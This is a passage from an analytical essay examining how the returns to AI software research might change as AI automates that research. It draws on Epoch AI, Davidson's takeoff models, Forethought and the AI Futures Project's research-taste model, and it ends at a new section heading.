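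The figure for efficiency growth is no more certain. In a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho reviewed estimates ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year and settled on about tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. He says his estimate might vary for arbitrary reasons. Replacing threefold with tenfold in the OpenAI calculation would raise the return, r, from 0.96 to about 2, so whether r is above 1 depends on which figure is used.

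Epoch AI's economic model of automation, *GATE* (2025), uses one version of the same equation for software and another for hardware. Hardware improvements apply only to new chips, whereas software improvements also apply immediately to every existing chip. In an equation of this kind, more capable AI can speed up progress by adding to research effort, but λ and β stay fixed unless the modeller makes them depend on capability.

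### Gains that appear only at large scale

All of these estimates come from a period of rapid growth in computing power. The compute used to train notable AI models has grown about fourfold a year. In its 2024 summary, Epoch AI warned that hardware growth might have enabled researchers to explore more complex algorithms, in which case software progress would be harder to sustain without it.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect experimentally in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started from an estimate by Ho and others that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to identify the innovations responsible.

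First they ran ablation experiments, in which researchers remove one component of a system and measure how much worse it gets. They trained a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an alternative, and measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well. It needed 1.87 times as much compute with a normalisation step in its older position, 1.67 times as much with an older method for adjusting the model's parameters, and 1.44 times as much with an older way of representing word order.

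These gains are modest, and their combined effect is smaller than their product. Gundlach and colleagues compared their modern Transformer with an LSTM, the standard type of language network before 2017. The product of the separate gains implied that the Transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient, but they measured 7.9. They suggest that old components perform worse in a modern system than in the systems they were designed for, so testing them one by one exaggerates each improvement. Including published estimates for the innovations they couldn't test brought the total to about 76, which is almost 300 times too small.

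Next they trained Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes. No amount of training can remove all of a language model's prediction error, but each tenfold increase in compute reduced the removable part by about 19% for Transformers and 14% for LSTMs. That difference compounds, so the Transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at the best level they compared directly. Extrapolating to the compute that labs used in 2017 gives a 77-fold advantage, which continues to grow with more compute.

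Later improvements to the Transformer had almost no such effect. A Transformer with 2017-style components improved with compute nearly as fast as a modern one.

Gundlach and colleagues identify one other important change whose benefit depends on scale. Guidance from 2020 was to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. A 2022 study, known as Chinchilla after its model, found that labs should increase model size and training data in equal proportion. Following the older advice becomes less efficient as training runs grow. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that correcting it was worth a factor of 3.7 by 2023.

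| Source of efficiency gain, at 2023 levels of compute | Factor |
|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with Transformers | 352 |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7 |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

This amounts to about 2.1-fold a year at the frontier. For a training run of 10^16 arithmetic operations, which is tiny by current standards, the total gain over the same period is only about 20-fold, or 1.3-fold a year. The figures have changed between versions of the paper, and Cunningham and colleagues report them as 2.5-fold and 1.5-fold a year. By either set of figures, efficiency doubled more than twice as often at the frontier as at small scale.

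The exact totals are very uncertain. The largest LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, and the 2023 figure is extrapolated from them by a factor of about 100,000. Changing the gap between the two slopes by 25% in either direction gives totals ranging from 485 to almost 36,000. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the progress in all of these cases, but more careful tuning of LSTMs at larger sizes could reduce that share. The experiments also didn't vary the training data, which Ho thinks may account for most software progress.

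Still, the direct measurements show the gap widening, which casts doubt on the high estimates of the research return because those estimates attribute all the growth in A to research effort. If efficiency at constant compute doubled less than half as often, the central estimate of 1.9 for language models would fall to about 0.7 to 0.85. This correction is rough, since progress at a tiny fixed scale may be a poor guide to progress at a large one.

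Scale dependence also makes A ambiguous. Gundlach and colleagues consider a lab that discovers no new algorithms and trains ever larger models with the same one, a Transformer that activates only some of its parameters at a time. The lab's efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM's, but it stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer.

### How compute enlarges the set of useful ideas

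In that example, larger computers make an existing idea more valuable, but they can also help researchers find new ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes research as drawing on pools of possible improvements, with new pools opening as compute grows.

A small experiment may not show that a new algorithm is better, because the improvement can be smaller than the gain from carefully tuning the old one. At a larger scale the advantage is obvious. If nobody had invented the Transformer, even a clumsy version tried at today's scale would beat an LSTM by enough that someone would soon notice. Forethought concludes that extra compute partly substitutes for research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing.

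Some techniques may barely work on small models. Labs train models to reason at length using reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which strengthens whatever the model did when it succeeded. If a model is so weak that it never succeeds, the method has nothing to strengthen. Forethought thinks this technique probably depends on scale but finds no conclusive measurements. By contrast, one study found that filtering the training data improves small models but eventually harms large ones.

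This is an expanding adjacent possible, and the historical record contains good evidence for it. But the expansion came at least partly from hardware. To see what that does to the estimates, suppose that the size of training runs, T, directly makes new improvements easier to find:

(1/A) dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(−β) T^κ

κ measures how strongly larger training runs open up new ideas. If R, T and A all grow at steady rates, and g stands for each one's growth rate, then:

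g_A / g_R = (λ + κ × g_T/g_R) / β

An economist who leaves T out would mistake the whole right side for the research return. If λ = 0.6, β = 0.9 and κ = 0.3, and compute and effort grow equally fast, the economist would measure a return of 1, but the true return at constant compute is 0.67. The measured value combines the rate at which researchers use up accessible ideas with the rate at which hardware supplies new ones. In a software intelligence explosion, hardware stops supplying new ideas.

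Forethought points out that scale dependence could also support the opposite conclusion. If each level of compute has its own pool of algorithms, past pools are weak evidence about the next one. An explosion that began after another large increase in hardware might find a much richer pool than any that human researchers have explored. That would make r more uncertain, but it gives no particular reason to expect r to be high.

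### If compute stops growing

Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of algorithms that need scale:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here C is AI capability, A is the quality of the algorithms a lab knows, and T is training compute. C rises in proportion to A, but only until A reaches T.

| A | T | Capability C | Measured efficiency, C/T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
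| 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 40,000 | 200 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

Between the second row and the third, researchers improve their algorithms tenfold and capability doesn't change. In the last two rows they discover nothing, but measured efficiency rises tenfold because the lab now has enough compute to use the algorithms it already had. Researchers usually estimate A by dividing capability by compute, which here would show rapid algorithmic progress in years when there was none.

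If compute stopped growing at T = 100, capability could never exceed 10,000, or T². A feedback loop that started with A at 10 would have a little over three doublings left before it reached this effective limit. Until then r could be well above 1, but after that capability conversion would be zero, and the explosion could not continue however high the research return was or however fast it was rising.

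Real algorithms depend less on scale than this. Gundlach and colleagues found some progress at small scale, and a Transformer beats an LSTM even in a tiny training run. Some gains in the ablation experiments also appear to be about the same size at any scale.

Cunningham and colleagues raise a stronger objection themselves. Labs may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they were planning large training runs. Nobody had much reason to look for the best algorithm at a fixed amount of compute, although academic groups with small budgets do some of this. If compute stopped growing, labs and their AI researchers would redirect their efforts, and they could achieve more than the slow historical progress at small scale suggests.

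Opinions differ on how much AI could improve without more compute. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho suspects that large gains at constant compute are hard to find, since otherwise someone would probably have found them already. But he also notes that models improved in the year before he wrote even though training compute hardly grew, and he credits better data. If AI can keep improving data without larger training runs, compute would limit progress much less. On balance, Ho expects compute bottlenecks to be strong, but he gives about a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year.

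### Separating compute from effort

More historical data of the same kind won't resolve this. Leading labs expanded their staff, chips and training runs together, so their records have the same problem as the US productivity data. When everything grows exponentially, many combinations of exponents fit equally well. The records also come almost entirely from research led by humans. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months, so that share must have been tiny before 2026.

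Ho and Whitfill therefore propose experiments. A lab could give randomly chosen researchers different compute budgets and compare how much they improve an algorithm. It could retrain models with old and new data to measure how much of the progress comes from data. It could also take improvements found in small training runs and check how many still work in large ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying labour as well as compute, and using AI systems in place of human researchers to reduce the cost.

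The large-scale tests would need as much compute as a leading lab uses for its best models, so few organisations could run them. A single round would also give only one value of r. To test whether r rises with capability, a lab would have to give successive generations of AI the same research problem and the same chips, and see whether later generations keep finding improvements after earlier ones have stopped.

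## Davidson's takeoff models: constant returns, then returns that fall towards a limit

Without such a test, anyone who models takeoff has to assume how the return to research, r, changes as AI improves. Tom Davidson did this in three studies between 2023 and 2025, the last two with co-authors. In all three, AI makes research much faster, and smarter models raise r above what extra copies alone would give. But as AI gets more capable, r stays roughly constant or falls.

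### Investment, effective compute and automation

Davidson published the first model with Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, as *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (2023). He defines takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. He calculates this time by dividing the distance between the two levels of capability by the speed at which AI crosses it.

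The distance is how much more effective compute it takes to train the second kind of AI than the first. Davidson's best guess is a factor of 10,000, but he finds anything from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100 million plausible. The evidence is loose. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and he guesses that two more jumps of that size, a factor of almost 100,000, might be enough to cover the distance. Comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggest a factor of only about 100.

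The speed of takeoff depends on effective compute, which is the product of three things: the efficiency of AI software, the computing power a dollar buys, and the dollars spent on the largest training run. All three are part of a loop. Investors pay for research and chips, which increases effective compute. Larger training runs then produce AI that can do more tasks, including software research and chip design. This speeds up research and raises GDP, which pays for even larger training runs. Davidson assumes that investment starts to grow much faster once AI can automate about 6% of tasks and investors realise AI's value.

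Even partial automation has a large effect in this model. If AI takes over half of all research tasks, human researchers can concentrate on the other half, which doubles output. If AI then does its half in unlimited quantities, output can rise by at most another factor of four, because humans still have to do the remaining tasks.

With Davidson's best guesses, takeoff lasts about 12 years if AI doesn't help with research or the economy, and about 5 years if it does. When he varied all the inputs at random, the median was 2.9 years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.8 years and a 10% chance of more than 12.5. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a mathematical summary of the same model, gives a median of 3.6 years.

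### Returns in the 2023 model

Davidson measures returns by the research return, λ/β. His longer *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) estimates it by dividing growth rates. Between 2006 and 2022, the computing power that a dollar buys in graphics chips grew by 28% a year, while cumulative spending on hardware research grew by 5.4% a year, so the estimated return for hardware is 28/5.4, or 5.2.

The software estimate is much less certain. The efficiency of image recognition grew by about 52% a year while spending on computer vision research grew by about 20%, which gives a return of roughly 2.5. Davidson halved this to 1.25 because he thought that researchers get unusually quick feedback on image recognition, and that people may tend to measure progress where it is fastest. His simulations use values from 0.8 to 5.

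The return to research on a technology falls by the same amount with each tenfold improvement, reaching zero at the technology's physical limit. For example, if hardware has a return of 2 and could still improve a million-fold, the return will be 1 after a thousand-fold improvement. But returns stay close to constant over the period Davidson's model is mainly about, and he found that the decline barely affected his results as long as the limit for hardware was at least 10^25 operations per dollar.

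Davidson ranks software returns as only the fourth most important input for takeoff speed, behind the compute needed to train fully capable AI, the distance from 20% to 100% automation, and the penalty for doing research in parallel. He reports that a software return of 2.5 instead of 1.25 would make takeoff faster and bring fully capable AI forward by about three years.

The effect isn't larger because takeoff doesn't depend on software alone while money and chips are also growing. Without automation, effective compute in his model eventually grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and software supplies only a third of that growth. By a rough calculation, a thousand-fold increase takes about 7.5 years at this pace. If only the software return changes, the same calculation gives 8.5 years at a return of 0.8 and 3.7 years at a return of 5. Automation would probably widen this gap, because faster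 software progress would also bring more AI researchers sooner.

Software returns matter much more after AI has fully taken over research. Davidson expected the first doubling of software efficiency after that point to take a month or less, because labs could run so many AI researchers. Later doublings would get faster if r is above 1 and slower if it is below 1.

### Compute for experiments

*Takeoff speeds report* argues that a shortage of compute for experiments would stop an explosion on a fixed number of chips only if each doubling of AI efficiency takes more than twice as many experiments as the last. Suppose a lab needs 100 experiments to double the efficiency of its AI. The same experiment then takes half as much compute, so the lab can run 200 experiments on the same chips. Davidson thinks the number of experiments needed is unlikely to rise faster than that when the lab only wants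 to run existing AI with less compute.

A shortage of compute is more likely to slow research when the lab wants smarter AI, because experiments on a more capable model may need at least as much compute as before. Davidson expects that the shortage would eventually hold back such improvements, but perhaps only after software had become hundreds or thousands of times as efficient. Labs could also reduce their need for compute by running smaller experiments, stopping unpromising ones early or relying more on theory.

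Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at about 50% from efficiency gains alone, and at 85% after including gains from smarter models. Accounting for limited compute for experiments lowered this to 70%, and accounting for the possibility that new algorithms depend on larger computers lowered it to 65%. These bottlenecks reduced the expected size of the explosion more, from about a 100,000-fold improvement in software to between 100-fold and 1,000-fold.

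### Taking hardware out of the loop

Davidson and Daniel Eth focus on that scenario in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They assume that AI does all the research and that the lab gets no new chips, and they estimate r by comparing the growth of AI software with the growth in the number of researchers.

For language models, Eth and Davidson start with Epoch AI's estimate that training efficiency doubled about every eight months. That estimate leaves out improvements made after the main training run, such as fine-tuning and better prompting. In particular domains, a single such improvement is often worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and occasionally about a hundredfold increase. The cost of running a language model of a given quality halved about every 3.6 months, but part of that came from cheaper hardware and lower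 profit margins. Eth and Davidson settle on an efficiency doubling time of about six months for both training and running models. They conclude that software has probably been improving faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which puts r above 1.

They also argue that efficiency understates progress, since AI has become useful mainly by doing new things rather than by doing old things more efficiently. For example, training with human feedback turned systems that only continued a text into helpful assistants, and it is hard to say how many doublings of efficiency that was worth.

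The main reason for caution is that AI software may not keep improving at this rate. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis of algorithms across computer science. It found that, on very large problems, about a quarter of algorithm families took less than a year on average to double in efficiency. Close to half had barely improved over several decades. If AI research moved to a very different kind of algorithm, its recent returns might be a poor guide to its later ones.

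### How the estimate of r goes from 1.4 to 1.2

Davidson and his colleague Tom Houlden then estimated how fast a software explosion would be and how far it would go, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They use the idea production function with research effort split into two parts:

dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β), where R = L^α C^(1−α)

L is the work that AI researchers do, C is the fixed compute for experiments, and α is the importance of researchers relative to compute. L is proportional to A, so each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λα−β). Progress therefore accelerates if r = λα/β is above 1. The central values are λ = 0.6, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, so r = 1.2.

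Davidson and Houlden measure A differently from Epoch AI. They count any improvement as a doubling if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would. The gain from smarter models is therefore already part of their r. They reach 1.2 in several steps:

| r | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | Starting point | Epoch AI's estimate of the research return in computer vision |
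| 2.8 | × 2 | More efficient training also produces smarter models |
| 4 | × 1.45 | Fine-tuning, prompting and similar methods improve models after training |
| 3 | × 0.75 | Compute for experiments used to grow but is now fixed |
| 1.7 | × 9/16 | Researchers can no longer look for algorithms that need ever larger computers |
| 1.2 | − 0.5 | Returns get worse as software improves |

The factor of 2 is the step that matters most to whether capability raises returns. If a lab's training becomes twice as efficient, it can train a model with twice the effective compute. Davidson and Houlden estimate that this is equivalent to doubling the number of AI researchers twice. Small machine learning experiments suggest about 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity suggest about 2.5. Davidson and Houlden give the experiments more weight and choose 2.

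The final r is very sensitive to this choice. If the later steps stay the same, 2.5 would give an r of 1.5, while 1.7 would give 1.02, almost exactly the boundary between acceleration and slowdown. If smarter models were worth no more than extra copies, r would be 0.6. So the central case for an explosion depends on a gain that nobody has measured for AI systems doing AI research, and the evidence Davidson and Houlden trust most puts r almost exactly at that boundary.

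This is also a one-off increase. Capability conversion goes up because the lab gets smarter researchers, but the factor is 2 whether those researchers are slightly or vastly better than humans. Capability therefore raises r to a higher constant, and r would keep rising only if the factor grew from one generation of AI to the next.

Davidson and Houlden also estimated r without any gains from smarter models. They got a value between 1 and 2, and concluded that r is fairly likely to be above 1 even without those gains. But this estimate omits the last three steps in the table, which would lower it to between 0.3 and 0.6 if applied in full. Applying them in full may be too harsh, because experiments need less compute when a lab is only improving efficiency, but the estimate still supports their conclusion much less than it appears to.

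The reduction for experiment compute could easily be larger. Researchers and compute both grew in the past, but the estimate of 1.4 attributes all the progress to researchers. If the two grew equally fast and each contributed half, as α = 0.5 implies, only half the measured return is due to researchers. Halving r at this step, instead of cutting it by a quarter, would make the final value 0.8.

Davidson and Houlden justify the smaller cut by arguing that the most important experiments are about as large as a leading lab's biggest training runs. Those runs have grown along with the supply of compute, so labs can't run more of these experiments than before. If the number of useful experiments hasn't grown, no cut is needed and r is 1.6. Their estimate is about halfway between the larger cut and no cut, which is a reasonable guess, but the range from 0.8 to 1.6 includes both a fizzle and a fairly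 strong explosion.

The models also multiply powers of labour (L) and compute (C), so doubling the number of AI researchers raises research effort by 41%, however many there already are. Scarce compute therefore slows research but never stops it. If labour and compute are worse substitutes than the models assume, each doubling of AI researchers will achieve less than the one before, and progress could slow even if good ideas were plentiful.

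To account for the fixed scale of hardware, Davidson and Houlden compare Epoch AI's 9-month doubling time for computer vision with OpenAI's 16-month doubling time at a fixed level of performance. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest a larger reduction in r for language models, which would leave it at about 1 or lower.

The last step has the least evidence behind it, because it rests on an analogy with other fields rather than on any observed decline in returns in AI. Davidson and Houlden observe that returns diminish faster in most fields than in software, and suggest that AI software may become more like the average field over time. They assume that r falls in equal steps and reaches zero at the limit, which they take to be about ten tenfold improvements away. Each tenfold improvement therefore lowers r by 0.17, and they expect three by 2030. But the simulations place the limit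 about eleven tenfold improvements beyond the point of full automation. Using that distance consistently would raise the starting r slightly, to about 1.3.

### The effective limit

After full automation, r keeps falling by a fixed amount with every doubling of A. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after one-sixth of the doublings remaining before the limit. If software could still improve by a factor of 10^11, progress would then accelerate until software was about 70 times as efficient as at the start, and slow down after that. If r started at 2.4, progress would accelerate for more than half of the remaining doublings.

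Davidson and Houlden estimate this distance by comparing AI with human learning. They suppose that the first AI able to automate AI research takes 10^28 operations to train, whereas a human brain performs about 10^24 in a lifetime of learning. AI training would then have to become 10,000 times as efficient to match the brain. Allowing for uncertainty, they put the factor between 100 and a million.

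They then ask how much more efficient than the brain a learning system could be. People see very little data for the number of connections in their brains, and if the brain followed the same rules as language models, more data could make its learning up to 100,000 times as efficient. Better teaching material could multiply efficiency by another 3 to 300, and focusing only on relevant subjects by 3 to 10. They list constraints on the brain that software doesn't have, such as slow signals between distant regions. Multiplying all of these factors together gives 4 to 14 factors of ten. They lower the top of this range to 10, partly because some gains may overlap, then add the gap between AI and the brain to get a final range of 6 to 16 factors of ten.

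This leaves room for gains far larger than the largest historical one they cite, a hundredfold improvement over three years. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* reaches a similar figure, about 12 factors of ten, but it also starts from a comparison with human learning, so the agreement isn't strong confirmation.

The assumption that returns decline in a straight line matters as much as the assumed distance to the limit. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that returns could collapse long before the limit if further progress required enormous experiments, or could stay about the same until software was within a factor of ten of it. In the second case, with a starting r of 1.2, progress would accelerate over almost the entire distance instead of only the first sixth. Epoch AI's estimates from historical data don't support any particular shape, because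 they assume that λ and β are constant.

### Where the headline numbers come from

The results also depend on how much faster research becomes at the moment of full automation. Davidson and Houlden imagine replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. In their equation, this 900-fold increase in labour makes research 15 times as fast. The extra researchers contribute a factor of only 2.8, because they duplicate some of each other's work and have to share compute. Faster thinking avoids the duplication and contributes a factor of 5.5.

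Surveys of AI researchers imply 10-fold to 28-fold speedups in software progress. Davidson and Houlden use a lower estimate, with a median of 8 and a range from 2 to 32, because weaker AI systems will probably have already found many of the easy improvements.

They then drew thousands of combinations of inputs at random, with r between 0.4 and 3.6. They measure progress in years of recent AI development, and attribute half of that progress to software and half to more compute. They find about a 60% chance that software alone would deliver at least three years of progress within one year, and about a 20% chance that it would deliver at least ten. Within four months, the chances are about 40% and 10%.

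The one-year result depends surprisingly little on r. Three years of overall progress is six years of software progress, so a lab that kept up its initial pace would need a speedup of at least 6 to achieve this in one year. Davidson and Houlden's range for the speedup gives this a 60% chance. Ten years of overall progress would need a speedup of at least 20, which has a 17% chance. These probabilities are almost the same as those from their simulations, so the simulations in which progress accelerates and those in which it slows must roughly cancel out.

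Over four months the difference is much greater. At a steady pace, three years of progress would need an 18-fold speedup, which has a 21% chance. The simulations give that much progress a 41% chance. Ten years of progress would need a 60-fold speedup, which is outside the range, but the simulations give it a 12% chance. Most of the chance of a very abrupt takeoff therefore comes from returns above 1, although the jump from automating research is enough to explain a fast one.

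One of their variants has a similar pattern. It begins before full automation, so the median r is 1.7 and the limit is three orders of magnitude further away. The chance of three years of progress in one year rises only from 56% to 59%, but the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises from 17% to 32%. Automation is also gradual in this variant, so higher returns aren't the only difference.

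Training a new model can take months, but a lab could still fit several generations into a year by using some of its efficiency gains to shorten training instead of making the next model smarter. When Davidson and Houlden accounted for this by requiring one extra doubling of software for each doubling of the pace, the chances changed by at most two percentage points.

### Whether the model is too detailed, and what it leaves out

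In the online discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, one reader objected that the model is "far more detailed than its inputs are known". The reader asked why fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm should be worth a factor of 3 to 30 rather than 300 or 3 million, arguing that the known laws of physics barely constrain the number.

Davidson and Houlden concede much of this in the paper. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation, trust at most one significant figure of the results, and describe the effective limit as an especially uncertain input. They argue that their broad conclusion holds in both variants: progress could easily be three times as fast as today, might be ten times as fast, and wouldn't be thirty times as fast without a major change in how AI works. But the variants share most of their guesses, so their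 agreement doesn't answer the reader's question.

The economists Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software explosion would continue beyond a tenfold improvement. In the central case, progress stops accelerating after a 70-fold improvement, so the disagreement there is smaller than it seems. Simulations with a high r and a distant limit differ most from their view.

Davidson and Houlden assume smooth trends and acknowledge that they don't model the possibility that superhuman AI would allow qualitatively new forms of progress. This is their most important omission for the question of rising returns. It covers an expanding adjacent possible, which their model can't provide evidence against because r falls by assumption. They also leave out the possibility that current methods stop working soon after full automation, so they expect to underestimate the extremes in both directions.

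In chess, the efficiency gain from better software depends on the level of play, so a single measure of efficiency can miss part of it. According to *Takeoff speeds report*, the 2021 version of Stockfish needs 100 to 500 times less compute than Fritz, a 1998 program, to match Fritz's play. But Fritz would need more than ten billion times as much compute to match Stockfish. Davidson notes that this conflicts with his model, in which the compute needed for every level of ability falls gradually. A new algorithm can make a level of performance practical that was out of reach before, and a model that only tracks gradual savings would greatly understate that progress.

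### Help from other fields

Davidson has since studied a different way for research to become more productive. In a 2026 working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, he, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek model several research sectors with spillovers between them, meaning that progress in one helps the others.

A small extension of the idea production function shows what spillovers can do. Let B be the level of technology in another sector, and let σ be the strength of its effect on AI software:

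(1/A) dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(−β) B^σ

If the other sector benefits equally from AI software and the two improve at the same rate, B^σ offsets part of the growing difficulty, so the effective value of β is β − σ. For example, if λ = 0.6, β = 0.7 and σ = 0.2, and AI does the research in both sectors with a capability conversion of 1, each sector by itself would have an r of 0.86 and gradually slow down. Together they have an r of 1.2 and accelerate. Someone who studied the two sectors separately would wrongly conclude that neither could take part in an explosion.

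Spillovers are one way the adjacent possible can expand. A method from statistics or neuroscience may give AI researchers something new to try, as larger computers did. But with a fixed σ, spillovers raise r to a higher constant, as the factor of 2 for smarter models does. For r to keep rising, the connections between fields would have to get stronger, or AI would have to keep making new fields useful to one another.

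Any spillovers from advances in chips to software research disappear when hardware is fixed. Different areas of software research, such as training methods and data generation, could still help each other, but an estimate of r for AI software as a whole already includes those effects, so adding them separately would count them twice.

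## The AI Futures Project's model: better research judgement makes each experiment worth more

Davidson and Houlden treat a smarter AI as equivalent to some number of extra copies of a weaker one. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, finds this an unnatural way to measure intelligence. Its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) instead tracks research taste, the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. A lab with better taste makes more progress with each experiment, which raises capability conversion but does not change β.

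### Research labour as a single quantity

The simpler approach is to estimate how much research labour of any kind a lab gets from better software. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, guessed that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency multiplies this labour by about 2^1.1, or 2.14. He was reasonably confident that the exponent isn't much below 1, but said he didn't have a very principled way to estimate it.

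Greenblatt expresses the increase in labour as a speedup, as if the lab's existing staff worked 2.14 times as fast. Hiring more people helps less than speeding them up, so he converts headcount to speed by raising it to the power 0.7. The 2.14-fold speedup is 1.1 doublings of speed, equivalent to about 1.6 doublings of headcount, which is not far below the 2 that Forethought uses.

To estimate r, Greenblatt also needed the research return. He assumed that efficiency had grown about 3.5-fold a year, while labour grew 1.6-fold and compute fourfold. He gave compute a weight of 0.4 because he guessed that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work 2.5 times as slowly. After a reader corrected an error in his first calculation, the result was 0.9 before conversion. Multiplying this by the conversion of 1.1 makes r about 0.99.

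He later moved towards a conversion of about 2, following Forethought's reasoning. Forethought's 2 refers to doublings of headcount, which equal only 1.4 doublings of speed, so r is about 1.26. If the 2 referred to speed, r would be 1.8. Greenblatt gave a software intelligence explosion a roughly 50% chance of being feasible, which seems reasonable for an estimate this close to the boundary.

### Why coding and judgement may behave differently

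Using a single conversion figure means treating all research labour as alike. The model's developers think it should be split into coding and research judgement. A lab with unlimited labour for writing experiment code can still run only as many experiments as its chips allow. If coding were the only useful kind of labour, progress on fixed chips could stall even if the historical data implied an r above 1. But using better judgement to choose a more informative experiment needn't take any extra compute.

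The model therefore calculates the output of experiments, X, from compute and coding alone:

X = [w C^(−0.155) + (1 − w) L^(−0.155)]^(−1/0.155)

C is compute for experiments and L is coding labour, both after a penalty for diminishing returns, and w is the weight on compute. The negative exponents mean that plenty of one input can't fully make up for a shortage of the other.

For example, let w be 0.7 and let both inputs start at 1. The model takes roughly the square root of coding labour to allow for duplicated work, so a hundred times as many coders raise L tenfold. X then rises by a factor of only 1.8. Ten thousand times as many coders raise it by a factor of 2.9, and even an unlimited number can't raise it more than tenfold.

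The developers are very unsure where this ceiling is. Their 90% interval for how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research runs from 2-fold to 201-fold. At the top of that range, more coding labour could keep speeding up research for a long time before compute became the main constraint. Kwa also doubts that the formula holds for superhuman researchers, who might learn to run the same experiments with less compute.

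### From capability to taste and back

The rest of the loop has four steps. Here A is the level of AI software, as before, and T is taste:

- Effective compute: E = training compute × A
- Taste: T is proportional to E^m
- Research effort: R = T × X
- Progress: dA/dt = R A^(1−β)

Better software raises effective compute, which gives the AI better research taste. Taste multiplies the value of every experiment, and the extra progress improves the software again. The exponent m is the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute.

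| Quantity | Median or default value |
|---|---|
| Exponent on the amount of coding labour | about 0.5 |
| Exponent on compute for experiments | 0.65 |
| Taste of a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, relative to the median | 3.7 |
| m, doublings of taste per doubling of effective compute | 0.248 |
| β, idea difficulty | 0.315 |

To see whether taste alone can sustain acceleration, suppose that AI does all the research and that compute and coding stay fixed. X is then constant and T is proportional to A^m, so the growth rate of A is:

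(1/A) dA/dt = constant × A^(m−β)

Progress accelerates if m is greater than β, that is, if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. The developers call this a taste-only singularity. Taste has no duplication penalty, so λ is effectively 1 and r is m/β.

In the median case, r is 0.248/0.315, or about 0.79. Each doubling of software efficiency improves taste by 19% but makes ideas 24% harder to find, so the growth rate falls by about 4.5%. Taste doubles only once software is 16 times as efficient, and each doubling of taste takes 2^(β/m−1) times as long as the last, or about 20% longer.

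The doublings get faster in 38% of the model's simulations. In 17%, each doubling takes less than 70% as long as the one before, which requires an r above 2. A lab can still reach superintelligence without a taste-only singularity, because the full model also includes better coding and growing compute. The median simulation takes about five years to go from AI that can do all of a lab's coding to superintelligence.

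### Is the link between capability and taste constant?

The model holds m constant within the human range. The developers also set limits on taste, so the growth of taste must eventually slow, but nothing in the model makes m increase.

The returns to research rise while AI is replacing people. The model averages research taste across a lab's researchers, and AI replaces those whose taste is worse than its own. The average rises slowly while AI is replacing only the weakest researchers, and faster once everyone relies on the AI's taste. Kwa thinks a simple average understates the influence of the best researchers, who can set the direction for a whole lab.

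Kwa also suspects that coding and taste may be two ends of a single range, from small tasks to large ones. His simplified model, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), has no separate term for taste. AI automates a growing share of research tasks, f, and people concentrate on the rest, as in Davidson's 2023 model:

dA/dt = (L/(1−f))^λ C^ζ A^(1−β)

L is now human labour, C is compute and ζ is the exponent on compute. At 99% automation, people can spend a hundred times as long on each remaining task. The automated share f follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. Capability conversion equals f multiplied by the steepness of the curve, so it is ten times as high at 90% automation as at 9%. After that it can hardly rise. Someone who measured rising returns during this period could easily mistake the completion of automation for a lasting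 increase in r.

The value of m is based mostly on judgement. The developers surveyed AI researchers about how much faster algorithms would improve if all of a lab's researchers had the taste of the best instead of the median, and the central answer was 3.7 times. They treat taste as an exponential function of a researcher's position in the human distribution, so each standard deviation above the median makes experiments about 1.5 times as valuable. A survey with 12 responses supports this relationship within the human range. Kwa doubts that it holds far outside that range, since it implies that a researcher nine standard deviations above the median would have ideas about 50 times as good.

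The survey doesn't show how quickly AI moves along this scale, so the developers looked at how fast AI had passed through the human range on various other metrics and assumed that taste would be similar. Takeoff speed in the model is very sensitive to this assumption.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) revised these inputs. Eli Lifland raised the parameter for how fast AI taste improves from 2.1 to 2.3, and the gap between median and top researchers from 3.7 to 4. With the rest of the median case unchanged, these changes raise m to about 0.29 and r to about 0.91. For the rate of improvement, Daniel Kokotajlo uses 3 and Brendan Halstead uses 2.69. The update also made takeoff somewhat slower, because the model now includes the time a lab needs to train a new AI before benefiting from better algorithms.

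### Measuring taste directly

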